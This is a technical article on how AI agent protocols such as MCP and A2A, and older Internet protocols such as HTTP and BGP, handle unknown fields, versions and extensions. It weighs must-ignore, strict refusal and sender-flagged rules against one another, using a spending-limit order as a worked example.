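# How AI agent communication protocols should handle unknown capabilities and extensions

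## Protocols between AI agents and what can go unrecognised

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking something up, running a tool, or handing part of a job to another agent. Most of these actions require exchanging messages with software that somebody else wrote. A communication protocol defines which kinds of messages exist, which fields each kind has, and what the other side may reply. Two widely used protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). Both are young and still changing, and the programs that use them do not all update at the same time. A message that follows newer rules can therefore reach older software, which has to handle the message even though it may have no code for some of the contents.

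### What a message looks like

MCP and A2A can both use JSON-RPC, a simple convention for asking another program to run one of its functions. JSON is a text format that writes data as named fields inside curly brackets, and RPC stands for "remote procedure call". A request for a price might look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "getPrice", "params": {"item": "toner"}}
```

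The `method` field names the function and `params` holds its input. The `id` is a label that the sender picks so that it can match the reply to the request. The reply repeats the label:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "result": {"usd": 18}}
```

If the receiver has no function named `getPrice`, the specification from the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) has it return a standard error in place of a result:

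```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "error": {"code": -32601, "message": "Method not found"}}
```

The sender can now tell that nothing happened, and why. (There is one exception. A message without an `id` is a notification, and the receiver must not reply to it, so an unknown method in a notification produces no error that the sender could see.)

The JSON-RPC specification lets a server return an error when an expected parameter is missing, but gives no instruction for unexpected parameters or other unknown fields. *JSON-RPC 2.0 proposal* (Koebler, 2007), an earlier draft, allowed a server to reject a request that it did not completely understand, such as one with additional fields. The final text does not include that rule, so protocols that build on JSON-RPC need their own rules for unknown fields.

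### MCP and A2A

MCP connects an AI application to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), calls the application the host, which runs one or more clients. Each client talks to a server, which offers something the model can use, such as a calendar or a database. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), every request states the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which are the features the client declares it can handle. A client can also ask for the same information about the server. The capabilities include a list of extensions, which are optional additions with their own identifiers. The Model Context Protocol page on versioning gives the example of `io.modelcontextprotocol/ui`, which lets a server supply an interactive screen for the user. Extensions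 are versioned separately from the core specification, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained on its blog, so a program can be up to date on MCP but not on an extension.

In the A2A protocol, a client agent hands a task to a remote agent, which carries it out without exposing its internal workings. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says more than 150 organisations support it. Each remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed place on its web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, the protocol versions it accepts, its capabilities (streaming, for example) and its extensions, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes a field that marks an extension as required. The client then names the extensions it wants to use in a header on each request. Version 0.3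 renamed the card's file in July 2025, so a client that follows an older guide looks for it under the wrong name.

In both protocols, either side can be the receiver, the party that must decide what to do with a message. Servers receive requests, clients receive replies and declarations, and any of these can contain something new.

### What can be unknown

Six kinds of element can go unrecognised. Some of these examples are invented.

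- A protocol version: a client declares MCP version `2026-07-28` to a server that implements only `2025-11-25`.
- A method: a client calls `tasks/search`, which an extension adds to A2A, on an agent that has only the core methods.
- A field: an order arrives with `"giftWrap": true`, and the seller's software has no field of that name.
- A value of a known field: a program that knows the task states "working" and "completed" receives "paused".
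- A capability: an Agent Card declares `"liveVoice": true` to a client that predates the feature.
- An extension: a request names a spending-limit extension that the receiver has never come across.

Sometimes a receiver recognises an element but does not support it. For the sender, the result is often the same as if the receiver had not recognised it. For instance, an MCP server must return the same error for a version it does not recognise and for an old one it no longer supports.

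A malformed element differs from an unknown one because the protocol describes it and the sender got it wrong. For example, an MCP server must reject a request that omits its protocol version. The clearest account of the difference comes from AG-UI, a protocol between agents and the applications people use them through, although the text is still an unratified draft. Under AG-UI's *Processing Model*, an event of an unknown type must not stop a run, but a `messageId` that holds a number must stop it. The sender of an unknown event type is probably newer than the receiver, so the receiver has no grounds for treating the event as an error. A number in `messageId` is a bug in any version, and a receiver that quietly converts it hides the bug until it turns up somewhere harder to trace.

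The line is difficult to maintain in practice, mostly because of unknown values in known fields. MCP requires clients to treat an unrecognised `resultType` (the field that shows whether a reply is final) as invalid. Under the AG-UI draft, the receiver would remove most unrecognised values and continue, but AG-UI's own reference implementation still fails the run when a message has an unknown role. Removing a value from a required place leaves the item around it malformed, so in that case the draft has the receiver remove the whole item.

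Software that receives `"maxSpned": 200` cannot distinguish a misspelling of `maxSpend` from a new field that it does not recognise.

### What the receiver can do

A receiver's minimal response to an unrecognised element is to ignore it silently, process the rest and reply as usual. The A2A guide to extensions permits this for any requested extension that an agent does not support.

A recipient can also ignore an element it does not recognise and report that it did so. The Aries RFCs' *Semver Rules for Protocols*, written for digital identity software, calls this best practice when a message comes from a later minor version. The recipient sends its normal reply and, separately, warns the sender that it could not process some fields. AG-UI's *Versioning and Compatibility* requires a warning when a translation for an older party loses meaningful content, but that warning goes to the developer.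 No warning is required if the translation removes only what the older party could not have acted on.

Refusing means returning an error and doing none of the work, as with "method not found".

A receiver that sits between two others, such as a gateway, can pass on an unrecognised element unchanged and let the next receiver handle it. In May 2026, a developer who signs as benbrandt proposed that programs using the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents, should preserve unknown values when they store or forward data. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a more selective gateway, which can allow, strip or reject each extension by its identifier.

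The remaining options are to ask and to guess. The A2A specification has a task state, "input required", in which an agent stops and waits for the client to send more information. Guessing means inferring the element's purpose from its name and surroundings. Under Koebler's proposal, the server "must not 'guess'". That rule was written with ordinary software in mind. Guessing is far more tempting with a language model, which can read a name like `spending-limit` and form a reasonable idea of its meaning.

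A model can ask about an unrecognised element or guess its meaning only if the element reaches it. A harness, the ordinary software that sends the model's tool calls and passes back the results, sits between the network and the model. If the harness strips unknown fields, as the AG-UI draft requires before anything reaches the application, the model can neither ask about them nor guess what they mean.

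### An order with a $200 limit

Suppose that a company's buying agent needs ten toner cartridges. It last saw them at $18 each, so it expects to pay $180, and it attaches a limit of $200 in case the price has risen. The price has in fact risen to $26, and ten cartridges now cost $260. Core A2A has no field for a spending limit, so the buying agent puts it in an extension. The seller's agent does not know the extension. (A careful client would have checked the seller's Agent Card first. This one did not.) With a few required fields left out, the request is:

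```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 41, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {
   "message": {"parts": [{"text": "Order ten toner cartridges."}]},
   "metadata": {"urn:example:spending-limit:v1": {"max": 200, "currency": "USD"}}
 }}
```

The table follows the order through each option. What a side "believes" is simply what its software will act on next.

| The seller's agent | What happens | The buyer's side believes | The seller's side believes |
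| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ignores the limit silently | The order goes through at $260 and the reply reports success | The order respects the limit | This was an ordinary order with no limit |
| ignores it and reports this to the buyer | The order goes through at $260 with a warning | The order stands, but without the limit | The buyer attached something it could not process |
| refuses | No order; the reply is an error | It has bought nothing, and this seller cannot apply the limit | It has sold nothing |
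| passes the order and limit to a supplier | The supplier decides | The limit applies, unless a reply shows otherwise | The supplier will deal with the limit |
| asks | The order waits | The order is open until it answers | The order is open until the buyer answers |
| guesses that the limit is $200 per cartridge | The order goes through at $260 and the reply reports success | The order respects the limit | The order respects the limit |

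Here, silent ignoring causes a silent failure, in which the receiver ignores part of the request but still reports success. Neither side has an error to investigate. If the price had stayed at $18, the exchange would have ended well and nobody would have discovered that the limit did nothing, so a developer testing the two agents at ordinary prices would have missed the problem.

A report helps the buyer only if it reaches the buyer, so a line in the seller's log is not enough. A2A has only a limited form of report, a recommendation that the response list the extensions the agent activated. The buyer's software could then notice that the spending limit is missing from the list, but a seller that did apply the limit might leave the list out. A warning that arrives with the reply may also come after the seller has taken the order. The buyer can then try to cancel, which under A2A may or may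 not succeed.

Refusing the order keeps the two sides in agreement, but the buyer gets no toner. At $18 a cartridge, refusal would have blocked a purchase that was within the limit. The buying agent's easiest next step is to resend the order without the limit, which buys the cartridges for $260.

If the seller's agent only passes the order on to a supplier, a supplier that knows the extension will decline the order at $260. Otherwise, the supplier faces the same choice as the seller's agent did, one step further from the buyer.

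Asking probably gives the best result in this case. The seller's agent asks what the 200 applies to, the buying agent answers that it is the most it may spend on the whole order, and the seller can decline or offer seven cartridges for $182. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and the task stalls if the buying agent shut down after placing its order.

A model that guesses must decide whether the limit covers one cartridge, one order or a month's spending, and whether it includes delivery, because the request doesn't specify. A capable model would probably choose the whole order, which is the natural reading. But a wrong guess is harder to find than a mistake that comes from silence, because the seller may reply that it kept to the limit.

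There are five views on what a protocol should prescribe: that receivers ignore what they do not recognise, that they refuse it, that senders mark what receivers must understand, that the parties agree on versions and capabilities beforehand, or that AI agents interpret unknown elements and ask when in doubt. The disagreement is largely about facts: whether agents notice that the other side ignored something, whether warnings and refusals change what agents do next, whether implementations follow the rules, and how each rule affects safety and security.

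## The case for ignoring what is not recognised

Email and the web rely on the must-ignore rule, under which a receiver skips the elements it does not recognise and processes the rest of the message. Its supporters argue that independent developers never upgrade on the same day, so if everyone must know about a new feature before anyone can use it, the protocol will more or less stop changing.

### The robustness principle

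The must-ignore rule comes from the robustness principle, advice for people who write network software. The earliest wording is in the RFC Editor's *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980), the US Department of Defense specification for moving packets of data between networks. It says that an implementation should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior", because different people would write the implementations and might read the specification differently. But the advice to accept input covers only what a receiver can interpret, such as a packet with technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". A receiver cannot interpret a spending limit it has never heard of, so the 1980 text only partly supports the must-ignore rule.

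The Internet's standards body, the IETF (1989), extended the principle to things the receiver does not know. Developers must assume that any list of values in a specification is incomplete. If a specification defines four error codes, the software must not break when a fifth arrives, though it may log the event. By the same reasoning, a program that knows the task states "working" and "completed" should survive the arrival of "paused". (Surviving it is the easy part. The program still has to decide whether to keep waiting for the task.)

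In *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, Carpenter (1996) added that, when in doubt, a receiver should discard faulty input without returning an error, unless the specification requires one. Carpenter gives no reason for this, but in the next item asks developers to be sparing with unsolicited packets, and error messages are often unsolicited.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that tolerating faulty messages lets errors become entrenched, but they treat extensions separately. If a protocol tells receivers in advance to ignore unknown parameters, a receiver that skips one is following the specification rather than being lenient. This form of the must-ignore view is more defensible because every receiver applies the same written rule, so a sender can predict what an older receiver will do with a newer message.

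### Header fields in email and HTTP

Emails and web requests begin with header fields, lines that each hold a name and a value, such as `Date: Tue, 15 Nov 2022 08:12:31 GMT`. Developers have kept adding new ones for decades. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, found no evidence of significant barriers to new header fields in email or HTTP, the protocol of the web, because clients and servers generally ignore the ones they do not understand or need.

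They also explain why email software follows the rule so reliably. Even basic delivery depends on header fields, so every email program must handle them. New fields appear often enough that every program regularly receives some it does not recognise. A program that failed on unknown fields would do so quickly and visibly, and its developers would have to fix it.

SIP, a protocol used to set up Internet phone calls, is a useful comparison because its header fields come from the same basic design. Many SIP calls pass through intermediaries that generally do not ignore unknown fields, so new fields do not reliably reach the other end. A new feature then stays unavailable until somebody updates the intermediary. This looks like good evidence for the must-ignore rule, but it isn't a clean test, because Thomson and Pauly attribute the slower deployment of SIP features to the larger number of active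 participants that have to support each one.

### Why one side can upgrade first

Suppose version 1.0 of an ordering protocol has the fields `item` and `quantity`, and version 1.1 adds an optional field, `preferredCarrier`. When an upgraded buyer orders from a seller still on 1.0, the seller skips the new field and ships with its usual carrier. When a buyer on 1.0 orders from an upgraded seller, the field is missing and the seller again uses its usual carrier. Once both have upgraded, the preference takes effect. No combination fails, so each company can upgrade when it likes.

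If sellers on 1.0 instead refused any order with an unknown field, an upgraded buyer would have to leave out `preferredCarrier` until it had confirmed that a given seller could handle the field. Sellers would have little reason to upgrade for a field that no buyer was sending.

This works because the change is additive, meaning that it adds something optional and leaves everything else unchanged. Under the Aries RFCs, a protocol can gain optional fields and new message types, or announce that a field is deprecated, with only a new minor version (from 1.0 to 1.1, say). Removing a field, making an optional one required, or changing the permitted sequence of steps incompatibly needs a new major version (2.0). If an upgraded seller required a new field, an older buyer's order would fail because the buyer would never send that field.

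Whether recipients can safely ignore a new field also depends on what the field means. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) allows new fields without a new protocol version only if recipients that do not recognise them can safely ignore them. A 2013 mailing-list thread about HTTP, *Considerations for new headers*, contains a blunter proposal that new header fields cannot change a message's meaning in an incompatible way. One participant suggested adding that the mere presence of a new field cannot compel a receiver to do anything in particular.

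A developer can check this condition by deleting the field and asking whether the sender would still want the receiver to act on the rest of the message. A buyer would still want an order filled if it lost its `preferredCarrier` field. But removing `"dryRun": true` turns a request for a rehearsal into a request to perform the action for real.

A server can safely ignore some HTTP fields but not others. A client can send `If-Modified-Since` to ask for a page only if it has changed since a given date. A server that ignores the field sends the whole page, which wastes some bandwidth but does no other harm. But a client can also tell the server not to apply a request if the server's data is in an unexpected state. A server that ignores this condition makes a change the client tried to prevent.

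The client may also be unable to tell whether the server ignored a field. Kistler (2025), a Microsoft developer, asked on the HTTP mailing list whether a success reply assures the client that the server respected a condition. Strauss (2025) answered that it depends on the reply. A "not modified" reply shows that the server processed `If-Modified-Since`. An ordinary success reply with the full page doesn't show whether it did, because a server that understood the field and one that ignored it can both send that reply.

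Some HTTP features avoid this ambiguity. When a client requests part of a file, the server can send that part with status code 206, or ignore the limit and send the whole file with status code 200. A server that predates the feature needs no new code because it already replies with 200, and the client can tell from that code that its request for a part had no effect. A2A's list of activated extensions could also show clients which requests had an effect, if agents had to send it.

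### Discarding and forwarding

A receiver that ignores an unknown field can discard it or keep it. The choice makes no difference at the final recipient, but it matters a great deal for software that passes messages on. Under Fielding's specification, a proxy (a program that relays web traffic) must forward header fields it does not recognise, while other recipients should ignore them. The exceptions are fields that the sender marks as meant for one connection only and fields that the proxy is configured to block or alter.

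RFC 2068, an early HTTP specification quoted by Ross Patterson, recommended forwarding unrecognised fields. Its successor, RFC 2616, quoted by Brian Smith, required this of "transparent" proxies. The rule is meant to let two ends adopt a new field without first updating or removing every proxy between them, a difficulty that SIP ran into.

Forwarding also limits what a version number can mean. An HTTP proxy puts its own protocol version on the messages it relays, so a new field can arrive under an older version number than the one its sender used. This works in HTTP because a field keeps the same meaning across all minor versions of a major version. A protocol in which `limit` meant "per item" in 1.1 and "per order" in 1.2 could not safely use this kind of proxy.

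Storage raises the same problem. Suppose an agent loads a purchase order, corrects the delivery address and saves it. If its software keeps only the fields it recognises, saving deletes the rest, including a spending limit that another program relied on. The agent only needed to keep the limit unchanged, without acting on it, which is the behaviour benbrandt proposes for the Agent Client Protocol.

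### Agent systems that ignore

Several agent protocols already take this approach in part, including A2A for unsupported extensions and the AG-UI draft for unknown event types. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) makes it a design goal. It describes a directory, developed at Cisco, where organisations publish records of what their agents can do and clients search those records by skill. Extensions should only add to a record, and nodes that do not implement an extension should be able to ignore it. Changes to the record format must not invalidate records already published.

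Skills in the directory have dotted names such as `nlp.summarization.abstractive`, and organisations can publish their own branches. A client that doesn't recognise a branch treats it as an "opaque leaf", a label with no usable structure. Organisations can therefore add branches without breaking anything, and clients that recognise a new branch can use it straight away.

The same leniency is riskier when it reaches search filters. A search names one skill and can add domains, such as healthcare, and features. For each of these the directory has an index, a list of the agents that match, and the result is the set of agents that appear on every list:

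result = skill list ∩ domain lists ∩ feature lists

If a domain's index is missing, the system treats that list as containing every agent, so the filter has no effect. Suppose that 400 agents offer summarisation and 30 of them are tagged for healthcare. With the healthcare index missing, a search for healthcare summarisers returns all 400. Muscariello and colleagues describe this as degrading gracefully, and for a person browsing a catalogue it probably is. A program that picks the first result and sends it a patient's notes would need to check the agent's record first. (A missing index is not quite an unknown element, but ignoring a restriction has the same effect in both cases: the sender gets more than it asked for.)

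### Ignoring and reporting

The must-ignore view is probably strongest when the receiver also reports what it ignored. The sender then finds out that part of its message had no effect, and an older receiver still does the work it can do.

The Aries rules are the most detailed example. Aries "agents" are identity software that need not include a language model. An Aries agent normally opens an exchange with the highest protocol version it supports. The table shows what a recipient that supports only version 1.1 should do.

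| Incoming message | What the recipient does | What it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| version 2.0 | rejects it | an error, `version-not-supported` |
| version 1.0 | accepts it and uses 1.0 | optionally, `version-with-degraded-features` |
| version 1.2, with nothing unfamiliar in it | processes it as usual | nothing |
| version 1.2, with unknown fields | ignores those fields and processes the rest | a warning, `fields-ignored-due-to-version-mismatch` |

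Before version 1.0, features are not yet stable, so a recipient should also reject minor versions that it does not support.

Under these rules, the recipient checks the version number and relies on the protocol's designers to make only compatible changes in a minor version, so it never has to judge whether an unknown field is safe to ignore. A sender that doesn't need the warning can continue as before.

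*HTTP 'Headers-Not-Recognized' Header Field* (Yevstifeyev, 2011) proposed a similar report for HTTP, a field in which one party could list the header fields it had not supported. Mark Nottingham objected, among other things, that the draft did not analyse how the report would interact with caches. A cache reuses stored replies, so it might, for example, give one client a report about another client's request. His larger objection was that the field was meant for debugging, but developers would be tempted to build on it as an alternative to must-ignore. Yevstifeyev withdrew the proposal in January 2011 after feedback of this kind.

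These objections carry less weight for agents that place orders. A cache should not answer a purchase request, and a buyer's software should rely on the warning because it may need to cancel the order. Whether a language model does anything useful with the warning is a separate question that has to be tested.

### The $200 order under this rule

If the seller's agent follows the must-ignore rule, it skips the spending limit and sells ten cartridges for $260. A supporter of the rule would answer that the buyer made the mistake. A spending limit fails the deletion test, so it should never have travelled in an element that receivers may skip. The buying agent could have asked for a price first, compared $260 with $200 in its own software, and placed no order. That costs one more exchange, but the limit then works with every seller, including those that have never heard of the extension. (The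 price could still rise between the quote and the order, unless the seller agrees to hold it.)

This is good advice for whoever designs the buying agent, but it doesn't help the seller's agent, which has already received the order. Reporting helps somewhat, but the Aries rules contain no instruction for a recipient to wait for an answer before doing the work.

Version numbers don't solve the problem either. Suppose the ordering protocol itself added `maxTotal` as an optional field in version 1.2. This is a compatible change under the Aries definition, since it adds an optional field and removes nothing. A seller on 1.1 would accept the order, ignore the limit and charge $260, with every party following the rules. The definition of a minor version requires new fields to be optional to send, but not safe to ignore. A seller that knows neither field can't tell that it can safely ignore `preferredCarrier`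 but not `maxTotal`.

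## The case for refusing what is not recognised

A strict receiver refuses any order that contains a field it does not know, so it does not have to distinguish `preferredCarrier` from `maxTotal`. It never drops a spending limit, but it also turns away a buyer who only wanted a particular carrier. Supporters of the strict view accept the unnecessary refusals because both sides learn from the error that something is wrong while the fault is still easy to fix.

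The fullest argument for strictness is *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), which Thomson and Schinazi wrote for the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that advises on the Internet's long-term design. They object to receivers that carry on after encountering something their specification gives no rule for, but they don't ask receivers to refuse everything new.

### Expected and unexpected elements

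Thomson and Schinazi distinguish three meanings of robustness: recovering from defects, withstanding attacks, and tolerating input that the specification does not cover. They still endorse the first two, but no longer consider tolerating unexpected input good practice in all cases.

A written rule for unknown fields lets the buyer predict what sellers will do with any field they don't recognise, even one that nobody has invented yet. Without such a rule, one developer writes a seller that skips `giftWrap`, another writes one that returns an error, and a third writes one that maps it to the closest field name it knows. The buyer then can't infer from a successful test with one seller how the others will behave. JSON-RPC has no rule for unknown fields, so this problem arises unless the protocol built on it adds one.

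This argument supports having a written rule of any kind, including must-ignore. It supports refusal only where the specification gives no rule. Some developers want the written rule itself to be refusal, which needs a separate argument about what an unknown element is likely to be.

Critics also disagreed about this gap. Joel Halpern (2022), discussing a draft on the IAB's architecture mailing list, raised the case of a message that looks correct but contains one type code the receiver does not understand. Halpern also hoped the specification would settle the matter, but expected developers to fall back on the robustness principle and tolerate the message if it did not.

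### Protocol decay

Suppose a popular buying agent has a bug and sends a quantity as the text `"10"` when the specification requires the number `10`. A seller's developer adds code that converts the text to a number to avoid losing orders, so the buyer's developer never hears about the bug. Other sellers add the same conversion, and other buyers start sending text because it works. A new seller that follows the specification then fails on real orders until it copies the workaround.

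Thomson and Schinazi call this feedback loop protocol decay. Eventually, new software has to be "bug-for-bug compatible" with old software, and developers can no longer write a working program from the specification alone. Each workaround also makes existing programs harder to change.

Thomson and Schinazi take an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS client can list its extensions in any order, but some servers closed the connection if the last one was empty. These servers were common, so client developers had to learn about the bug and always put a non-empty extension at the end. The example is slightly awkward for the strict view, because the servers were refusing a legal message. Refusing messages without support in the specification also forces everyone else into workarounds. Thomson and Schinazi accept that this is a problem, and they want the specification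 to strongly back any intolerance.

One argument is that a protocol has two stable states. If most existing software is strict, a faulty newcomer fails at once and its developer has to fix it, so most software stays correct. If most existing software is tolerant, the faulty newcomer works, and a strict newcomer loses partners until it becomes tolerant too. This is presented as an observation about widely used protocols, without counts. The mechanism is plausible, though, because developers judge a program mainly by whether it works with the software other people already run.

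### Why a fatal error gets a fault fixed

Thomson and Schinazi call it "virtuous intolerance" when software stops with a fatal error even though it could have tried to recover. A developer who sees such an error on the first day of testing still has the code open and can fix the fault in minutes. If the receiver had recovered silently, the developer might not have discovered the fault until a $260 bill arrived months later.

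This works only if strict receivers are common enough that new software soon encounters one, and if the party that made the mistake receives an error detailed enough to explain it. The error also has to reach someone who can act on it, which is easiest when a person is using the software and sees it fail. Thomson and Schinazi say that detailed error messages helped developers improve their implementations of QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic. They allow an exception for servers that would otherwise answer every message from unauthenticated senders, because an attacker could exploit the flood of replies.

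With AI agents, a model may be the first to read an error. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes one kind of error that the model reads and can recover from, and another that it never receives. A change proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, puts every failed check of a tool's input into the first kind so that the model can correct its call.

Returning the error to the model helps with the call in progress, but it may weaken the longer-term argument for strictness. If an outdated instruction makes a model misspell a field, the model can read the error and repair the call on every run, and the developer who wrote the instruction may never find out. A strict receiver would need to report the error to a developer as well as to the model.

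### Why early software matters most

Thomson and Schinazi argue that a protocol's first implementations should be the strictest. Later developers copy whatever existing software accepts, so an early quirk can spread to later implementations. They concede that leniency helps a new protocol get started, as it did for the early Internet, but think that it postpones the work and eventually adds to it.

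Thomson (2022) explained on the mailing list that leniency suited the 1980s because the people writing the software were collaborators on a research project and could sort out a loose specification among themselves. Agent protocols are young and still have loose ends, but they lack that small group of collaborators, since most of the developers who build on A2A will never meet.

MCP has already had this kind of problem. Its tools describe their inputs in JSON Schema, a language for stating which fields a piece of JSON may contain. JSON Schema has several versions, and MCP did not specify which one applied, so implementations diverged and some checks failed. Model Context Protocol's *Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as default dialect* set a default version. Thomson and Schinazi prefer this remedy, which they call active maintenance. When developers find that a specification is unclear, they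 repair it and then update the software to match.

### Closed schemas

JSON Schema also offers the simplest way to put the strict view into practice. By default, data may contain properties that the schema does not declare. Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` closes the schema, so that any undeclared property makes the data invalid, as JSON Schema's *object* sets out. Here is a call with a misspelt spending limit:

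```text
Declared fields:                 item (text), maxSpend (number, optional)
Call:                            {"item": "toner", "maxSpned": 200}
"additionalProperties": true     accepted; the tool runs without a limit
"additionalProperties": false    rejected; "maxSpned" is not a declared field
```

The closed schema catches the mistake without having to work out whether `maxSpned` is a misspelling or a new feature.

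Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends a closed schema for tools that take no input. For other tools, practice has been looser. In August 2025, the developer abloomston (2025) complained that MCP's official TypeScript toolkit silently ignored unknown parameters, so that tools ran with missing data after a typing error. The proposed fix was a strict setting, off by default so that existing code would keep working. Toolkits would therefore continue to ignore unknown parameters unless developers turned the setting on.

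A month earlier, ihrpr (2025) had also found the toolkit's own checks too loose to catch typing errors, but complained that an alternative, mcp-types, was too strict. MCP servers can add custom fields to their messages, and a client with strict checks fails on any field it does not recognise. ihrpr proposed dropping unknown fields instead. Similarly, the MCP Python toolkit's code for the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, *v2026_07_28*) includes message types that ignore extra fields.

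The two complaints are compatible because they concern different parts of a message. A server publishes a list of each tool's inputs, the client reads it before calling the tool, and the server can notify the client when the list changes. An undeclared input is therefore probably a mistake, and refusing it does little harm. Nobody publishes a complete list of the custom fields that MCP servers might add to their replies, so an undeclared field there is more likely to be a feature that the client does not yet support.

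Closed schemas are also awkward to extend. Suppose one schema defines an address with a street, city and state, and a developer combines it with a second schema that adds a `type` (residential or business). If the first schema is closed, it rejects `type`, even though the second declares it. JSON Schema later added the `unevaluatedProperties` keyword, which takes both schemas into account, but it only helps if the author of the original schema left it open.

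### When refusal disconnects a network

The best-documented failure of strictness is in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the networks that make up the Internet use to announce which addresses they can reach. Two neighbouring routers keep a session open and use it to exchange routes, along with attributes that describe each route. From 1989, the specification required a router that found an error in a message to close the whole session.

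*Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (RFC 7606; Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015) explains that closing the session discards every valid route along with the faulty one, and can cut off a neighbour that did not cause the error. Routers pass on certain attributes that they do not recognise without checking them, so a malformed attribute can cross many routers before it reaches one that understands it. That router then closes its session with whichever neighbour delivered the message. When the session restarts, the neighbour sends the same route again, and the cycle repeats until somebody removes the route, as APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023) describes.

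Thomson and Schinazi say that few implementations followed the rule, and that many treated the affected route as withdrawn and kept the session. RFC 7606 turned this practice into precise rules with four levels of response. The right-hand column of the table gives a rough equivalent for a seller's agent.

| Response | What the router does | For a seller's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session reset | Closes the session and loses all its routes | Cuts off the buyer and drops all its orders |
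| Disable an address family | Ignores all further routes of that type in the session | Takes no more orders of that type |
| Treat as withdrawn | Removes the routes in the faulty message | Refuses this order |
| Discard the attribute | Keeps the route without the attribute | Fills the order without the field |

Chen and colleagues generally prefer treating the route as withdrawn. A router may discard an attribute only if it has no effect on which routes the router chooses, and designers of new attributes must assume that discarding is unsafe unless careful analysis shows otherwise. The router must also log the whole faulty message. Treating a route as withdrawn can still leave some destinations unreachable or send traffic in circles inside a network, but Chen and colleagues judged that less harmful than closing sessions.

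BGP therefore stayed strict about the faulty message but became more willing to keep the connection open. Its error-handling levels apply to attributes that a router recognises but finds malformed, so they are better evidence on how much to refuse than on whether to refuse something unknown. An agent protocol could still borrow the presumption. A seller that could not show that an unknown field was harmless to drop would refuse the order but keep trading with the buyer.

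Some router software kept closing sessions. In June 2023 a small Brazilian network announced a route with an attribute that most routers did not recognise and forwarded. Juniper's routers, which partly supported the attribute, treated it as an error and closed their sessions, disrupting networks thousands of miles away. In *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling*, benjojo (2023) then sent random attribute data to several makers' software and found five products that would close sessions. One maker, Extreme Networks, replied that this was proper behaviour under the older specification. In May 2025 another corrupt attribute affected about 100 networks, according to benjojo's *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (2025). *NLRI Error handling*, a draft by Decraene and Scudder (2025), aims to remove more of the cases in which routers must still reset.

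William Herrin (2023) defended the reset on a network operators' mailing list, arguing that closing the session all but forces an operator to step in, whereas if distant routers silently try to handle a bad route, its owner has to guess why traffic is going astray. This is an argument for virtuous intolerance, but in BGP the error often goes to a neighbour that only relayed the attribute. Agents that work through gateways and intermediaries could have the same problem.

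### Old software and split communities

Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that people can update. Bernard Aboba (2022) doubted that this advice covers enough of the Internet, since many devices are past the end of their support and nobody has a financial reason to maintain them. He recalled a maker of network access equipment that, in the 1990s, took over most of a shared list of code numbers without registering them. The equipment was so common that other developers added a setting to accept the unregistered codes, and they couldn't remove it for almost a decade. If they had refused the codes, they would have had to tell customers that they couldn't get online because of a protest against another company.

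Thomson and Schinazi allow such workarounds if developers document them and plan their removal. By that standard, Aboba's switch was acceptable, if very slow. Agent software is probably easier to update than a home router, since much of it runs as a hosted service, but a company may depend on an MCP server whose developer left years ago.

Refusal also excludes people, sometimes on purpose. Thomson and Schinazi consider deliberate exclusion legitimate, but admit that it can split a protocol's users into groups whose software no longer works together, and that this may do more harm than the earlier tolerance did. If half of all selling agents refused orders with a certain payment extension and the other half refused orders without it, buyers would in effect face two protocols. To guard against this, Thomson and Schinazi suggest first finding out how many deployments a change would affect, then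 giving those deployments a plan and time to move.

Concerns about how broadly the advice applies persisted until the document was published. The July 2022 draft had a harsher title, *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*. Brian Carpenter, who had edited the 1996 version of the principle, thought most of the draft was correct but objected that it claimed to apply everywhere. By October, Schinazi (2022) reported that the tone had changed significantly, with more about maintenance and less about the principle.

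The IAB approved the text, but not unanimously. At its meeting on 1 February, it decided to add a note recording concerns about "how broadly it applies in all situations" (IAB, 2023). Its chair, Mirja Kühlewind (2023), wrote that the document did not have the consensus of the wider IETF, and that the IAB had not tried to assess whether it did. Joe Touch (2023) also objected to the note because it called the guidance valid, which he argued a committee's approval could not establish.

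## The case for letting the sender mark what must be understood

The buyer and whoever designed the fields know that a seller can safely skip `preferredCarrier` but not `maxTotal`. Supporters of a third view conclude that no single rule suits every unknown element. Under their scheme, the sender flags anything that changes the meaning of the message as must-understand. A receiver refuses the message if it doesn't understand a flagged element, and skips any other element it doesn't recognise.

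### What a correct flag saves

In an illustration with invented numbers, a seller receives two messages, each with one field it does not recognise. Ignoring the first field, a timestamp, causes a loss of 0.01, while ignoring the second, a spending cap, causes a loss of 100. Refusing either message causes a loss of 1, because somebody then has to fix the problem or find another seller.

| What happens | Timestamp | Spending cap | Total cost |
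| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seller ignores both fields | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |
| The seller refuses both messages | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The buyer flags only the cap | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| The buyer flags both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The buyer flags neither, or the seller does not read flags | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |
| The buyer flags only the timestamp | 1 | 100 | 101 |

Correct flags give the lowest total, but it is only 0.99 lower than the total from refusing everything, so the flags have to be very reliable. If buyers forget to flag a fraction *f* of their caps, the average total is 1.01 + 99*f*. This reaches 2, the strict seller's total, when buyers forget to flag one cap in a hundred.

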